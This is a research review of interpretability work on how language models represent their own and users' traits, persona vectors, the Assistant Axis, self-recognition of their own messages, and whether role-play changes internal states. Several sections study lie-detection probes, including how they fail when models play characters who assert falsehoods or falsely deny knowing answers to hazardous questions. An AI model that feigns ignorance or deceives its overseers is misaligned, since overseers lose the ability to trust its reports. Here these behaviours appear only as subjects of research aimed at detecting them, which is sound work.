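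An experiment by Kumar and colleagues suggests that a probe can detect a trait in text the model didn't write. They had the original OLMo model process replies written by its retrained versions and projected the activations onto seven persona vectors. The "impolite" vector separated replies that a judge had marked as contemptuous from the rest with an AUC of 0.98. The original model hadn't written these replies, so a high value doesn't require the model itself to be in an impolite state.

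Steering with a persona vector can also have less effect than the vector's name suggests. Kumar and colleagues wanted the model to push back more often when a post called for it. Steering away from the "sycophantic" vector raised the rate of pushback on such posts only from 16% to 20%. Steering along a direction computed from replies that did push back raised it to 39%, but also raised the rate of pushback on posts that didn't call for it from 1% to 5%.

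### The Assistant Axis

The *Assistant Axis*, which Lu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, measures how close a model is to its default character. From the average activations they had collected for each role, they take the fully played ones, average them, and subtract the result from the average for the model's ordinary answers to the same questions:

axis = (average over default answers) − (average over fully played roles)

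Lu and colleagues found this by looking for the directions along which the roles differ most. In Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the first of these directions had evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and ghosts, bards and tricksters at the other. The default assistant was about 3% of the way in from one end of this direction, but well inside the range on the other main directions. The axis points in much the same direction as the first, with a cosine above 0.71 at each model's middle layer.

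A projection onto the axis measures how far the speaker is from the default assistant, but it doesn't identify the speaker. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far away, though the demon gives more harmful answers.

No demographic probe measures this, but the axis can affect whether the model claims demographic attributes at all. When told to play an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen said Alibaba had developed it. After Lu and colleagues steered it away from the assistant end of the axis, it claimed it was born in São Paulo. Qwen has no true birthplace to check this against, and only its output changed.

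They also followed the axis through conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed close to the default during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of the model's own nature. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. The model's position seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before, so "drift" may overstate how much carries over from one reply to the next.

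The position somewhat predicts behaviour. The further Qwen's first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often it answered a harmful question on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Lu and colleagues also tried *activation capping*, which moves activations up to a chosen point on the axis whenever they fall below it. This cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four standard tests.

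Since the axis comes from averages over replies, it raises the same question about authorship as persona vectors do. When Lu and colleagues gave replies from Gemma's chat version to the base model, the base model's main directions were almost identical to the chat version's. Much of the structure must therefore come from how a model processes such text, even without training as an assistant.

Kumar and colleagues separate the effect of the text from the effect of the model that reads it. They first had the original OLMo read its own replies and those of one retrained version. The retrained model's replies lay only 0.06 standard deviations further from the assistant end of the axis. When the retrained model read those same replies, their position shifted by 0.63. This second shift can't come from the wording, which hadn't changed. Retraining may have changed the speaker that the model represents,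 or only the way it encodes text in general.

### The same attribute in the user and in the assistant

The best way to compare the user and the assistant would be to run the same procedure on the same attribute for both. Sofroniew and colleagues do this for emotion. They had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with a separate, randomly chosen emotion for each speaker. They then computed separate sets of vectors for each speaker's emotion on the human's turns and on the assistant's turns, four sets in all.

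They found that the vector for a speaker's emotion on that speaker's own turn was nearly the same for the human and the assistant, and they found no significant representation specific to either speaker. They compared the directions of these vectors but didn't report how accurately each set identifies the emotion, so the result doesn't show whether one speaker's emotion is easier to read than the other's.

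*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) comes closer to comparing accuracy. In its basic experiment, a prompt to Qwen3-32B describes eight characters in four sentences each, and each description implies one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery, without naming it. A probe at the end of each sentence predicts the traits of all the characters so far. It is almost always right about the character being described and does well on the previous one.

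In a second version, the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. The results were similar for both, except that the traits of the user's characters seemed to remain readable for longer. In a third, the user and the assistant each described themselves in one of their turns, and the results didn't differ from those for invented characters. Bogdan and Lindsey conclude that information about the user or the assistant has no special status. However, the assistant's descriptions were part of prepared prompts, so this experiment compares how the model processes text about two speakers. It doesn't test whether the model has traits of its own that are readable before it writes.

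There doesn't seem to be a published equivalent for age, gender or education. That leaves comparisons between separate studies, which are indirect.

| Study | Target | Probe | From the text or word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Attribute assigned to an invented user | 91–98% accuracy | 92–98%, according to Garg |
| Sun and colleagues | Persona assigned to the model | AUC of 0.73–0.97 | Perfect, from the system message |
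| Kumar and colleagues | Style of a human's reply | 65.4% balanced accuracy | 59.9% |

The results in the table aren't enough to conclude that models represent their users more clearly than themselves, because the studies use different models and measures. Sun and colleagues also use probes with 30 persona classes, while Chen and colleagues use probes with two to four classes. In the third study, the target isn't an attribute of the model.

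A direct test could follow the design that Sofroniew and colleagues used for emotion. A researcher would have a model write dialogues in which the user and the assistant each have an independently chosen age, delete the instructions, and run the model under study on the remaining text. One probe would predict the user's age from the user's turns, and another the assistant's age from the assistant's turns, with a text classifier trained on each speaker's words as a baseline. To test whether a probe can predict output that doesn't exist yet, the researcher would then have the model under study write the assistant's next reply, and a judge would estimate the assistant's age from that reply. If a probe at the last token before the reply predicted the judge's estimate better than a text classifier trained on the conversation so far, it would be using information about the coming reply that the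 classifier couldn't get from the words alone.

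## Does the model store its own traits separately from the user's?

Language models don't seem to store the user's traits and their own in separate fixed places. The models examined so far use one direction for a trait while the text is about the person who has it, and a different direction once the text has moved on to someone else. About half of the open models in one large comparison also mark which messages they wrote, but that mark carries no information about traits.

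### "Current" and "previous" instead of "user" and "assistant"

In an April 2026 experiment, Bogdan and Lindsey gave Qwen3-32B lists of eight characters. One list begins with George, who collects smooth stones and watches raindrops run down windows, and Mark, who is bad at poker because his face gives everything away. For each character introduced so far, the probe has to predict which of 15 traits that character has.

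An ordinary linear probe can't do this, because it gives one answer per token, and on Mark's sentences it would have to return both Mark's trait and George's. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore trained several linear classifiers together, with a *router* for each character that learns which classifier to use. At a token with activation vector h, classifier k gives a list of scores zₖ, one per trait, and the character's router gives that classifier a weight αₖ. With four classifiers, the prediction for the character is

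p = softmax(α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + α₃z₃ + α₄z₄)

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The router computes its weights from h in the same way, by multiplying h by a learned matrix and applying softmax. On one of Mark's sentences, classifier 1 might return "honest" and classifier 2 "calm". Mark's router should then choose classifier 1, and George's should choose classifier 2. Nobody tells the classifiers how to divide the work.

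After training, one classifier had specialised in the character the text is describing, and another in the one described just before. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the *current-entity* and *prior-entity* slots. The two classifiers' weights correlate at only 0.11, so the direction for "the current character is calm" is almost unrelated to the one for "the previous character is calm".

The overall accuracies are consistent with this. The probe was right 29.7% of the time with one classifier, 47.0% with two, and 56.3% with four. A probe that always identified the current character's trait and was at chance on the rest would score about 27%, and one that also identified the previous character's trait would score about 46%. Much of the remaining gain comes from the first character, whose trait stays readable late in the text.

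When the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, the same current and previous slots appeared. The router used different classifiers for the user's characters depending on who was speaking. If the model had a fixed slot for what the user describes, the router would have used the same classifier on everyone's turns. Another classifier specialised in the current speaker's older characters, so it read the assistant's on the assistant's turns and the user's on the user's turns. Slots like this one varied between model families, while the current and previous slots appeared in every model tested.

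In Qwen3-32B and two larger models, the slots also looked the same when the user and the assistant each described themselves. These self-descriptions came from prepared prompts, so they can't show how a model stores traits it acquired in training.

Danilov and colleagues did find a difference for acquired traits. Some features for the assistant's own character, such as being eager to chat, stay active when the model plays a persona but not when it writes about characters in a story. Steering these features changed the personas but not the story characters, except when the assistant broke into the story to address the user. The model evidently distinguishes a character it speaks as from one it only describes.

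### A user probe on the assistant's turn

A probe trained at the end of users' messages learns from tokens where the user is the current speaker, so on the assistant's turn it should read the assistant's trait. In the fractions conversation, such an age probe might return "adolescent" throughout Rosa's slangy reply, and a dashboard that updated at every token would show that as the 70-year-old man's age. To read his age during the reply, a researcher would need a second probe, trained on the assistant's turns with the user's age as the label.

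A drop in a user probe's accuracy on the assistant's turns is poor evidence that the model no longer represents the user's traits, because the information may have moved to a direction the probe doesn't read. If a user probe correctly reads the assistant's traits, the model may represent both speakers in the same way, with no self-model involved.

Chen and colleagues' control probes avoid the problem because they stop at the user's last message. It is less clear whether their reading probes do, because the added sentence is about the user but belongs to the assistant's turn. That sentence may make the user the current entity again, but Bogdan and Lindsey didn't test sentences like it.

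One experiment tested whether Qwen3-32B uses the copy of a trait that it carries forward. In a list such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", activations were replaced with those from a prompt in which Alice had a different trait. Replacing them on Alice's own words changed the model's answer to whether anyone on the list was tall. Replacing them on Bob's words, where a probe can still read Alice's trait, had almost no effect. However, the model did use the carried copy to work out who came after Alice, and steering the copy made the model more likely to report that neighbouring characters had opposite traits.

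If chats work the same way, the model draws on the user's own messages to answer questions about the user, and a user trait that a probe finds in the middle of the assistant's reply may instead help the model compare the two speakers.

### Whose emotion does the model represent before it replies?

Emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 follow the same pattern as the slots. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same set of vectors represents the emotion of whoever is speaking, human or assistant. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that the model represents the present speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's, which would correspond to the "current" and "previous" slots.

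The method for computing these vectors includes a cleaning step that makes them less likely to respond to features unrelated to emotion, such as the topic. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) used this method to build emotion vectors for Llama 3.1 8B. It ran about 800 emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, found the 58 directions that account for 85% of the variation in the model's activations on those dialogues, and removed those directions from every emotion vector.

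*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) points out that the same emotion vector can respond to the situation of a fictional character, the user or the model itself. The reading alone therefore doesn't identify whose emotion it is. In Claude, readings near the end of the user's message and just before the reply had a correlation of only 0.11, while a replication on Llama 3.3 70B found a correlation of 0.63. The earlier reading therefore accounts for about 1% of the variation in the later one in Claude and about 40% in Llama (the squares of the correlations).

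Llama may not yet have switched from the user's emotion to its own at that token. It may also tend to mirror its users, in which case the vectors would correctly reflect the assistant's emotion. Or the vectors may be responding to words in the user's message. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) found that simple averages of static word vectors, computed without a language model, reproduce much of the evidence that such directions represent emotion concepts. This holds even when the stories never name the emotion, because a story about a desperate man will mention things like arrest and unemployment.

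Claude's result is harder to explain by wording, because the readings differ between the two tokens even though the user's words are available at both. For Llama, it would be useful to check whether the readings before the reply predict the reply's emotional tone, as they did in Claude.

### The same text in three roles

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (October 2026), Li, Li and colleagues tested whether models mark their own messages, meaning those that the conversation attributes to the assistant. They took short, neutral texts, such as a description of a page in a ledger, and placed each one in an assistant message, a user message and a system message. None of the texts contains "I" or "you", and the model under test hadn't written any of them.

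A classifier that saw only the text could do no better than guess the role, but the marker before the text states the role outright. It would therefore be unsurprising if a probe could recover it. Li and colleagues ask something more specific, which is whether the assistant's version stands apart from the other two. They write the activation at each token as

h = c + u + ε for an assistant message, and h = c + ε for a user or system message

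where c is the content, u is an offset that marks the message as the model's own, and ε is everything else. They call u the *self-index*. To detect it, they divide the distance between the user and system versions by the average distance from the assistant version to those two. If all three versions are equally far apart, the ratio is 1. After the first layer of Qwen3.8-27B it is 0.26, so the user and system versions are about four times closer to each other than to the assistant's.

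A layer shows the offset if the assistant's version is the odd one out in at least 80% of 75 test texts. A model shows the offset if any layer beyond the first third does. Li and colleagues also asked each model who had written the message. They counted a model as recognising its own messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for them than for anyone else's.

| | Models |
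|---|---|
| Offset, recognises its messages (7) | Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, GLM-5.3-Flash, EXAONE-4.0.1-32B, MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B |
| Offset only (6) | GLM-4.6V-Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, phi-4, Granite-4.1-30B, Granite-4.2-30B |
| Neither (12) | Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Gemma-4-31B, Seed-OSS-36B, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, Moonlight-16B-A3B, OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-2-13B, Apertus-8B, MiMo-7B-RL, MiMo-VL-7B |

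Every model that recognised its own messages also had the offset. If recognition and the offset were unrelated, this would happen about 0.4% of the time. The models' ability to recognise their messages varied widely, though. With written reasoning, gpt-oss-120b claimed 97% of its own messages and none of the others, while EXAONE claimed 17% of its own and 5% of the system's. GLM-4.6V-Flash claimed 9% of its own and none of the system's, which put it just below the cut-off for recognition.

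Li and colleagues then edited the offset in six of the seven models that recognise their messages. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant's and user's versions of a text differ most. They replaced the assistant version's values with the user version's along those directions only. The rate of "you" fell to 7% or less in every model. The reverse edit made the models claim users' messages as their own, almost always in some models but only slightly more often in GLM-5.3-Flash. The models could still report the last number in the message, so the edits hadn't stopped them from reading it.

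A guessing game tested whether the offset affects anything besides answers about authorship. One message announces that its writer has chosen a secret number. The model should say "Go ahead" if it wrote that message, and guess if the user did. With one version of the instructions, removing the offset made gpt-oss-120b go from always acting as the chooser to never doing so. In Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, removing the offset changed nothing, but adding it to the user's announcement made the model act as the chooser in up to a quarter of games.

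### What the chat template contributes

Some of the offset comes from formatting. Qwen3.8-27B's chat template inserts an empty reasoning block before the assistant's earlier messages. When Li and colleagues left that block out and had the model answer without reasoning, the offset remained on the message text in only 9 of 64 layers, and the rate of "you" answers fell from 79% to 10%. With reasoning switched on, the model still identified 63% of its messages as its own. Hiding similar formatting from the two gpt-oss models weakened their recognition of their own messages much less.

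All seven models that recognise their messages have templates that add something to the assistant's earlier turns. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B share the architecture of Qwen3.8-27B, but their templates add nothing, and neither has the offset. Li and colleagues suspect that training models to act as agents produces the offset. The templates could explain at least part of the difference more simply. They can't explain all of it, because phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B have the offset without any added formatting, although neither recognises its messages.

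The template also changes how a model describes itself. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) tested eight pairs of base and chat models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on prompts such as "What does it feel like to be you?" A judge model marked whether each answer contained a disclaimer ("I'm just an AI") or a claim to experience ("I feel").

| | Base model | Chat model without template | Chat model with template |
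|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claims to experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

The rate of disclaimers is 24 percentage points higher in the chat model than in the base model, and using the template raises it by another 17 points. The chat model claims to have experiences in 15% of its answers without the template and in almost none with it.

In three of the chat models, Maczan computed a direction for disclaimers, again as a difference between two averages. When the models ran without a template, adding this direction brought disclaimers back to at least the level they have with the template. With the template on, adding the direction raised disclaimers by 21 points on average, and subtracting it lowered them by about 16. For Qwen 2.5 7B, however, subtracting the direction lowered disclaimers by less than a random direction of the same size, which lowered them by 25 points,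 so the subtraction result is weak evidence for that model.

Linear probes also detected the disclaimers from the activations, with an average AUC of 0.82, but they may be detecting wording, since nearly all disclaimers use a few stock phrases. The behavioural result matters more for work on self-attributes, because removing the template to get rid of the role markers also changes how the speaker describes itself.

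### Trait content and authorship

Most of these results are about different things. The slots hold the traits of the current or previous person, and the self-index marks whose message it is. One activation vector can hold both, and a trait can be represented the same way whoever the message is from. So Bogdan and Lindsey's finding that the assistant's self-descriptions have no special status is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that assistant messages are distinct, though the two teams tested different models.

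The offset can still change a trait probe's output. If the probe's weights are w, moving a text from a user message to an assistant message changes the weighted sum by w·u, plus any contribution from the change in ε. The toy probe for a college education had weights (0.9, −0.4, 0.6) and a bias of −0.5, and it gave x = (2, −1, 0.5) a total of 2.0, or a probability of 0.88. If the offset is u = (−1, 0.5, −1.5), the same text in the assistant's role gives (1, −0.5, −1), which has a total of 0 and a probability of 0.50.

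If the offset is the same for every message, the probe still ranks speakers correctly, and a researcher can repair it by changing the bias. This won't help if the probe is reading the wrong speaker's slot. Comparing AUC with accuracy on the assistant's turns would help tell these problems apart, because a constant offset affects only accuracy.

For some traits, w·u is unlikely to be zero. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* had a model reflect on the same dialogue once as the user and once as the assistant, then took the difference between the average activations as a direction for the user's role. The directions for most of 20 assistant-like traits, such as "cooperative" and "rational", pointed somewhat away from it. The overlaps were modest, but a probe for cooperativeness could still give a higher score in the assistant's role partly because of the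 role itself.

Traits can also serve as evidence of authorship when no role marker shows who wrote a text. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, showed Llama 3.1 70B one-sentence news summaries and asked whether it had written them. As the ordinary assistant, it claimed 85 to 88% of its own summaries and almost none by humans. It claimed 89% of those it had written as a librarian but only 5% of those it had written as a pirate. It claimed summaries by its base version just as readily as its own, so it seems to judge whether it *could* have written a text. Changing the displayed persona therefore changes the model's answer in this test, whereas Li and colleagues used neutral texts to prevent that.

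*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with separate storage. In the test, a user's message says that a coin flip will decide between a harmless task and a harmful one, then breaks off at "it came up". The model has to predict the user's next word, so the assistant's preferences shouldn't matter. Most base models gave heads and tails about equal probability after Nguyen averaged over the order of the tasks and the assignment of the coin's sides. The chat version of Qwen 2.5 14B gave the harmless side 83%, and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B gave it 54%.

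The more strongly the assistant rejected a harmful task when asked directly, the more that task tended to bias the coin flip (a correlation of 0.62 across six models). Further training on bad advice about extreme sports or risky investments, which changed only how the assistant answers, lowered Llama's figure for the harmless side to just over 40%.

This experiment measured predicted words and didn't use a probe, but it suggests that a probe for the user's intentions could pick up some of the assistant's preferences even during the user's turn. Nguyen can't tell whether the assistant's character affects how the model represents the user, or whether training has made harmless continuations more likely whoever is speaking.

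## When a model plays a role, do its internal states change or only its words?

Some internal states change with the role more than others. A model told to play Darwin will assert false beliefs from the Victorian era, but probe readings of those claims barely move towards "true". Probe readings of which tasks the model prefers partly shift to match the role.

Whether a role changes a model's internal states or only its words matters for any probe trained on role-play. When a system message tells a model to play Rosa, the 40-year-old tutor, researchers can label the activations "40". That label may describe only a way of talking, with the rest of the activations unchanged from the default assistant's. Or playing Rosa may also change what the model represents as true and what it would choose, and a probe for "40" could then pick up those changes instead of age. Studies of truth and preference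 offer the best evidence, because a role can openly contradict the default assistant on both.

### Darwin and the aether

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, chose characters whose mistakes are well documented. They used ten historical people, such as Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types, such as an Athenian chronicler. A language model wrote 120 statements of each kind for every persona. For Darwin, they include these:

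| | Darwin would accept | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of false statement, which differ only in whether the character would endorse them.

Sturgeon and colleagues induced each persona in four ways. They described it in a system message, gave the model up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life without naming the person, fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in character, or used *character training*, the most thorough method. In character training, they started from a written description of the character's worldview, trained the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then trained the model on self-descriptions in character. Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character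 in every test answer with the system message, in 98% after fine-tuning, and in only 50% with the biographical examples.

The truth probe is a logistic regression trained on 800 true and 800 false statements, read at each statement's last token. Raw scores shift with formatting and training, so Sturgeon and colleagues rescale them:

calibrated score = (z − f) / (t − f)

Here z is the raw score, and f and t are the average scores of known false and true statements. If f is −3 and t is 2, a statement with a raw score of −2 gets 0.2.

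For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on bad medical advice, which makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations too. They also inserted a false claim into each model's side of a conversation and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift in truth score | Defends the claim | Reasons from it |
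|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.20 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

(The shift for character training is the rise relative to the false claims that the person would have rejected. The other two compare the same claims before and after training.)

Fine-tuning on answers in character changed the model's answers far more than the probe's readings. When challenged about the aether, the model fine-tuned to play Darwin replied "I confess I am no physicist" and withdrew the claim while staying in character. Such models defended true statements 65% of the time when the person they were playing would have accepted them, so they don't give in to every challenge.

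But the probe scores these claims oddly even when the model isn't playing a role. The persona's false beliefs averaged 0.43 after fine-tuning, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above ordinary false statements, which score 0. Llama presumably doesn't represent the aether as having a 38% chance of existing. The probe may respond partly to how plausible a sentence sounds or how often similar sentences occur in text, and Sturgeon and colleagues accept that it may track likelihood or coherence.

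The medical-advice comparison also needs some care, because its two figures cover different statements. The shift of 0.28 comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people behind them, which are very different from claims about the aether. The 56% covers all 13 categories of statement, including plain errors such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". The models also defended those errors at high rates, although the errors' truth scores rose by only about 0.01, so whether a model stands by a claim is not a clean measure of belief either.

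The amount of training doesn't explain the gap. With 7,049 examples each, a model trained on Ada Lovelace's voice shifted by 0.17 and defended 3% of its false claims, while one trained on bad medical advice shifted by 0.44 and defended 46%.

Character training is the hardest case to interpret because the size of its effect depends on the probe. The effect is 0.20 with a probe retrained on the new model, 0.04 with the original probe, and 0.39 with the original direction and a fresh calibration. The training rotated the truth direction, leaving a cosine of 0.40 between the old and new probes. At the same layer, the cosine was 0.58 after training on bad medical advice and 0.82 after fine-tuning on answers in character, so character training rotated the direction more than either.

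### A flat-earther's activations

Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's turn. They report that moving them to the assistant's turn makes little difference, but the statements were still supplied by researchers, not generated by the model. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used the models' own answers. Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models played 15 characters who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther and a party member from Orwell's *1984*. For each question, the default assistant gave a true answer and the character gave a false one.

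Most earlier truth and lie probes separated true from false answers on Llama, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed "You are a helpful assistant", so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. When Von Klinski and colleagues placed both kinds of answer after the same persona prompt, one probe's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another's from 0.90 to 0.33, both worse than guessing.

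Some of these probes seem to measure whether an answer follows instructions rather than whether it is true. In one test, the model is asked to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The probes then score a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong answer in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes gave higher truth scores to the wrong answers, and the remaining probe scored false answers above true ones on some of the other tests. A truth probe trained on plain statements, much like the one Sturgeon and colleagues used, had an AUC of 0.07.

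This could also explain one of their results. Under a system message, the truth scores of claims Darwin would accept fell less than those of claims he would reject, and the same held for all 15 personas. A probe that partly measures obedience to the instruction would produce that pattern even if the model's view of the facts hadn't changed, because the instruction calls for a statement about the aether.

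Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included questions where the system message orders a wrong answer. The true answer there disobeys the instruction and is unlikely, so the probe can't use obedience or likelihood as a stand-in for truth. It reached an AUC of 0.976 on Llama with both answers under the persona prompt, and stayed above 0.90 on the Gemma models.

So the activations still encode the answer the default assistant would give, even while the model plays a flat-earther who denies it. This rules out the strongest claim about how roles change internal states, that the role overwrites the assistant's knowledge. We still don't know whether the model uses that knowledge when it writes as the flat-earther.

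### What would an evil persona rather do?

Preferences are a better test of whether a model's internal state changes, since a character's tastes should affect its choices. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and let them choose which to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real chat requests, competition maths and harmful requests.

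From the choices, they computed a utility μ for each task. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the project, gives the model behind this step:

P(choose A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference between two utilities into a probability. If A's utility is 1 higher than B's, the model should choose A about 84% of the time. The probe then predicts a task's utility from the activations at the end of the user's message. It has no sigmoid because a utility can be any number.

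On new tasks, the probes' predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On topics left out of training, the correlations were slightly lower, at 0.83 and 0.87. The text of the tasks alone explains some of this accuracy. In the earlier report, a probe on sentence embeddings reached 0.35 on unseen topics, compared with 0.82 for a probe on Gemma's activations. Gilg and colleagues used a stronger text encoder for this comparison, and their probes still predicted the utilities better.

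They trained this probe on the default assistant, then applied it while Gemma played six other characters. The most informative is an evil persona called Damien Kross, whose choices correlate slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15). The probe's predictions correlated with Kross's choices at 0.24, whereas a probe that always returned the assistant's preferences should show a slightly negative correlation.

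The probe's reading therefore changes with the role, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in Kross's utilities. A probe's predictions also reflect the preferences of the persona it was trained on. When Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on one non-assistant persona and tested it on another, its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the training persona and at 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing.

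The wording of the conversation could produce some of the movement. To check, Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma replies that fulfilled either a harmful request or a harmless one on the same topic. The table shows the average score for harmful replies minus the average for harmless ones.

| | Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on a text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

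Only the probe on Gemma's activations changed sign. The text encoder moved in the same direction, though, and its ranking of true and false statements did flip when the prompt told the model to lie. On Qwen, the preference for harmless replies shrank under the evil persona but didn't reverse.

### Steering the choice

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma by adding the preference direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other. At a strength of 6% of the typical activation's length, switching the sign changed Gemma's probability of choosing the first task from about 0.01 to 0.99. Random directions had no effect. The same direction, trained only on the assistant, changed this probability for the six other personas from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average.

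When Gilg and colleagues steered towards a harmless task, the evil persona chose that task against its instructions. This suggests that the direction doesn't just make the model obey its persona prompt more strictly. They don't rule out that the direction makes a task more salient rather than more attractive.

On open-ended questions, the same push made the evil persona more evil, while the assistant's rating for evil stayed at the bottom of the scale. The direction evidently doesn't add the same content to every speaker.

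There are three reasons not to conclude that every persona uses the same preference system. Deleting the direction from Gemma's activations left 98 to 99% of its choices unchanged, so the direction isn't necessary for most of them. On Qwen, where the probe is more accurate, steering had little effect, although that pilot used only ten pairs of tasks. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, the assistant's probe failed on that persona, with a correlation of −0.10.

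That failure could be due to fine-tuning or to the use of Qwen, since the successful transfers between prompted personas were all in Gemma. On the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the assistant's probe predicted the choices of all eleven fine-tuned characters better than the assistant's own preferences did.

The results also changed as the project went on. In the earlier report, the assistant's probe correlated at −0.16 with the preferences of a sadist, also called Damien Kross, and steering shifted choices by about 17 percentage points. The later experiments used a slightly different token for the probe, a different set of tasks and an earlier layer for steering. The conference abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* calls the representation "largely shared across personas", while the revised paper says only that some preference information transfers.

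### Truth readings that flip

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that probe readings of facts can change, although in the results so far only preferences seem to. They trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B and included examples from a game of "opposite day", in which the model has to give wrong answers, so that the probe wouldn't simply follow the model's behaviour. Then they replayed a conversation in which the assistant talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

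By the end, the probe scored false answers to questions about chakras higher than true ones, while its readings of general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers changed similarly, with accuracy falling from 78% to 0% on chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general ones.

Two further experiments suggest that the role is the cause. In a scripted argument between two AIs about whether they are conscious, the probe readings switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. The readings changed much less after science-fiction stories, which contain equally strange claims but don't give the model a part to play.

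Von Klinski and colleagues tested the same model, Gemma 3 27B, and their probe kept ranking true answers above false ones. The relevance of the questions can't explain the disagreement, because their model also answered questions about the shape of the Earth while playing a flat-earther. Their roles came from a one-line prompt, whereas in the chakra conversation the assistant had already made such claims over several turns. The probes also differ in their training data and in the token they read.

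Another possible explanation is that Lampinen and colleagues' probe reads something close to "what this speaker would say". Gilg and colleagues' preference probe behaves this way. For the default assistant, it separates true from false statements quite well, with a gap of 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma. When the model plays a compulsive liar, the gap reverses to −1.84. Nobody trained that probe on truth, so it presumably separates the statements because the assistant favours true ones and a liar favours false ones. Running von Klinski and colleagues' probe on the chakra conversation would show whether the assistant's knowledge can still be read there too.

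Context affects these readings even when the model isn't playing a role. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma) found in four models that adding context changes both the direction and the length of the vector that represents a statement's truth. A probe's score may therefore change because the model's assessment changed, or because the same assessment now lies along a direction the probe doesn't measure.

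### Performance or change of state

Lampinen and colleagues think the flipped readings they found show a model playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues call role-play shallow because the truth readings hardly moved. If "role-play" can describe both a reading that flips and one that stays still, using the term doesn't help us choose between the two views, and they must be compared by their predictions.

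Suppose an age probe is trained on a model that has played many 15-year-olds and 70-year-olds. If a role is only surface behaviour, the probe detects the instruction or the resulting style of speech. Steering along the probe's direction should make replies sound older, but it shouldn't change which of two tasks the model picks. Probe readings of general facts should also be the same for both ages.

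If playing a 70-year-old character changes the model's internal state, its choices should also shift towards what that character would pick. If the older characters used to train an age probe all prefer gardening to coding, the probe's weights for "70" may partly reflect that preference. The probe could then classify a 30-year-old character who loves gardening as 70, even before the character mentions it.

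The evidence best fits a mixture in which general knowledge mostly stays the same, preferences shift partly, and claims central to the role can shift a lot in the readings of some probes. An age probe trained on role-play would therefore probably pick up some of a character's tastes along with its age, but we would learn little from it about what the model knows. This prediction extrapolates from results on truth and task choice, and age may behave differently.

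A persona direction can also track the wording of a reply rather than the deeper state its name suggests. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) computed persona vectors for deception by contrasting deceptive characters with honest ones, then tested the vectors on a dataset where a model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without using any activations, already ranks lies above honest replies with an AUC of 0.92.

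The harder test keeps only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer", some of which are lies and some honest. On Llama and Qwen, the three main persona directions separated the lies from the honest replies no better than random directions can. Another direction contrasts questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. It did separate the two kinds of reply on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third.

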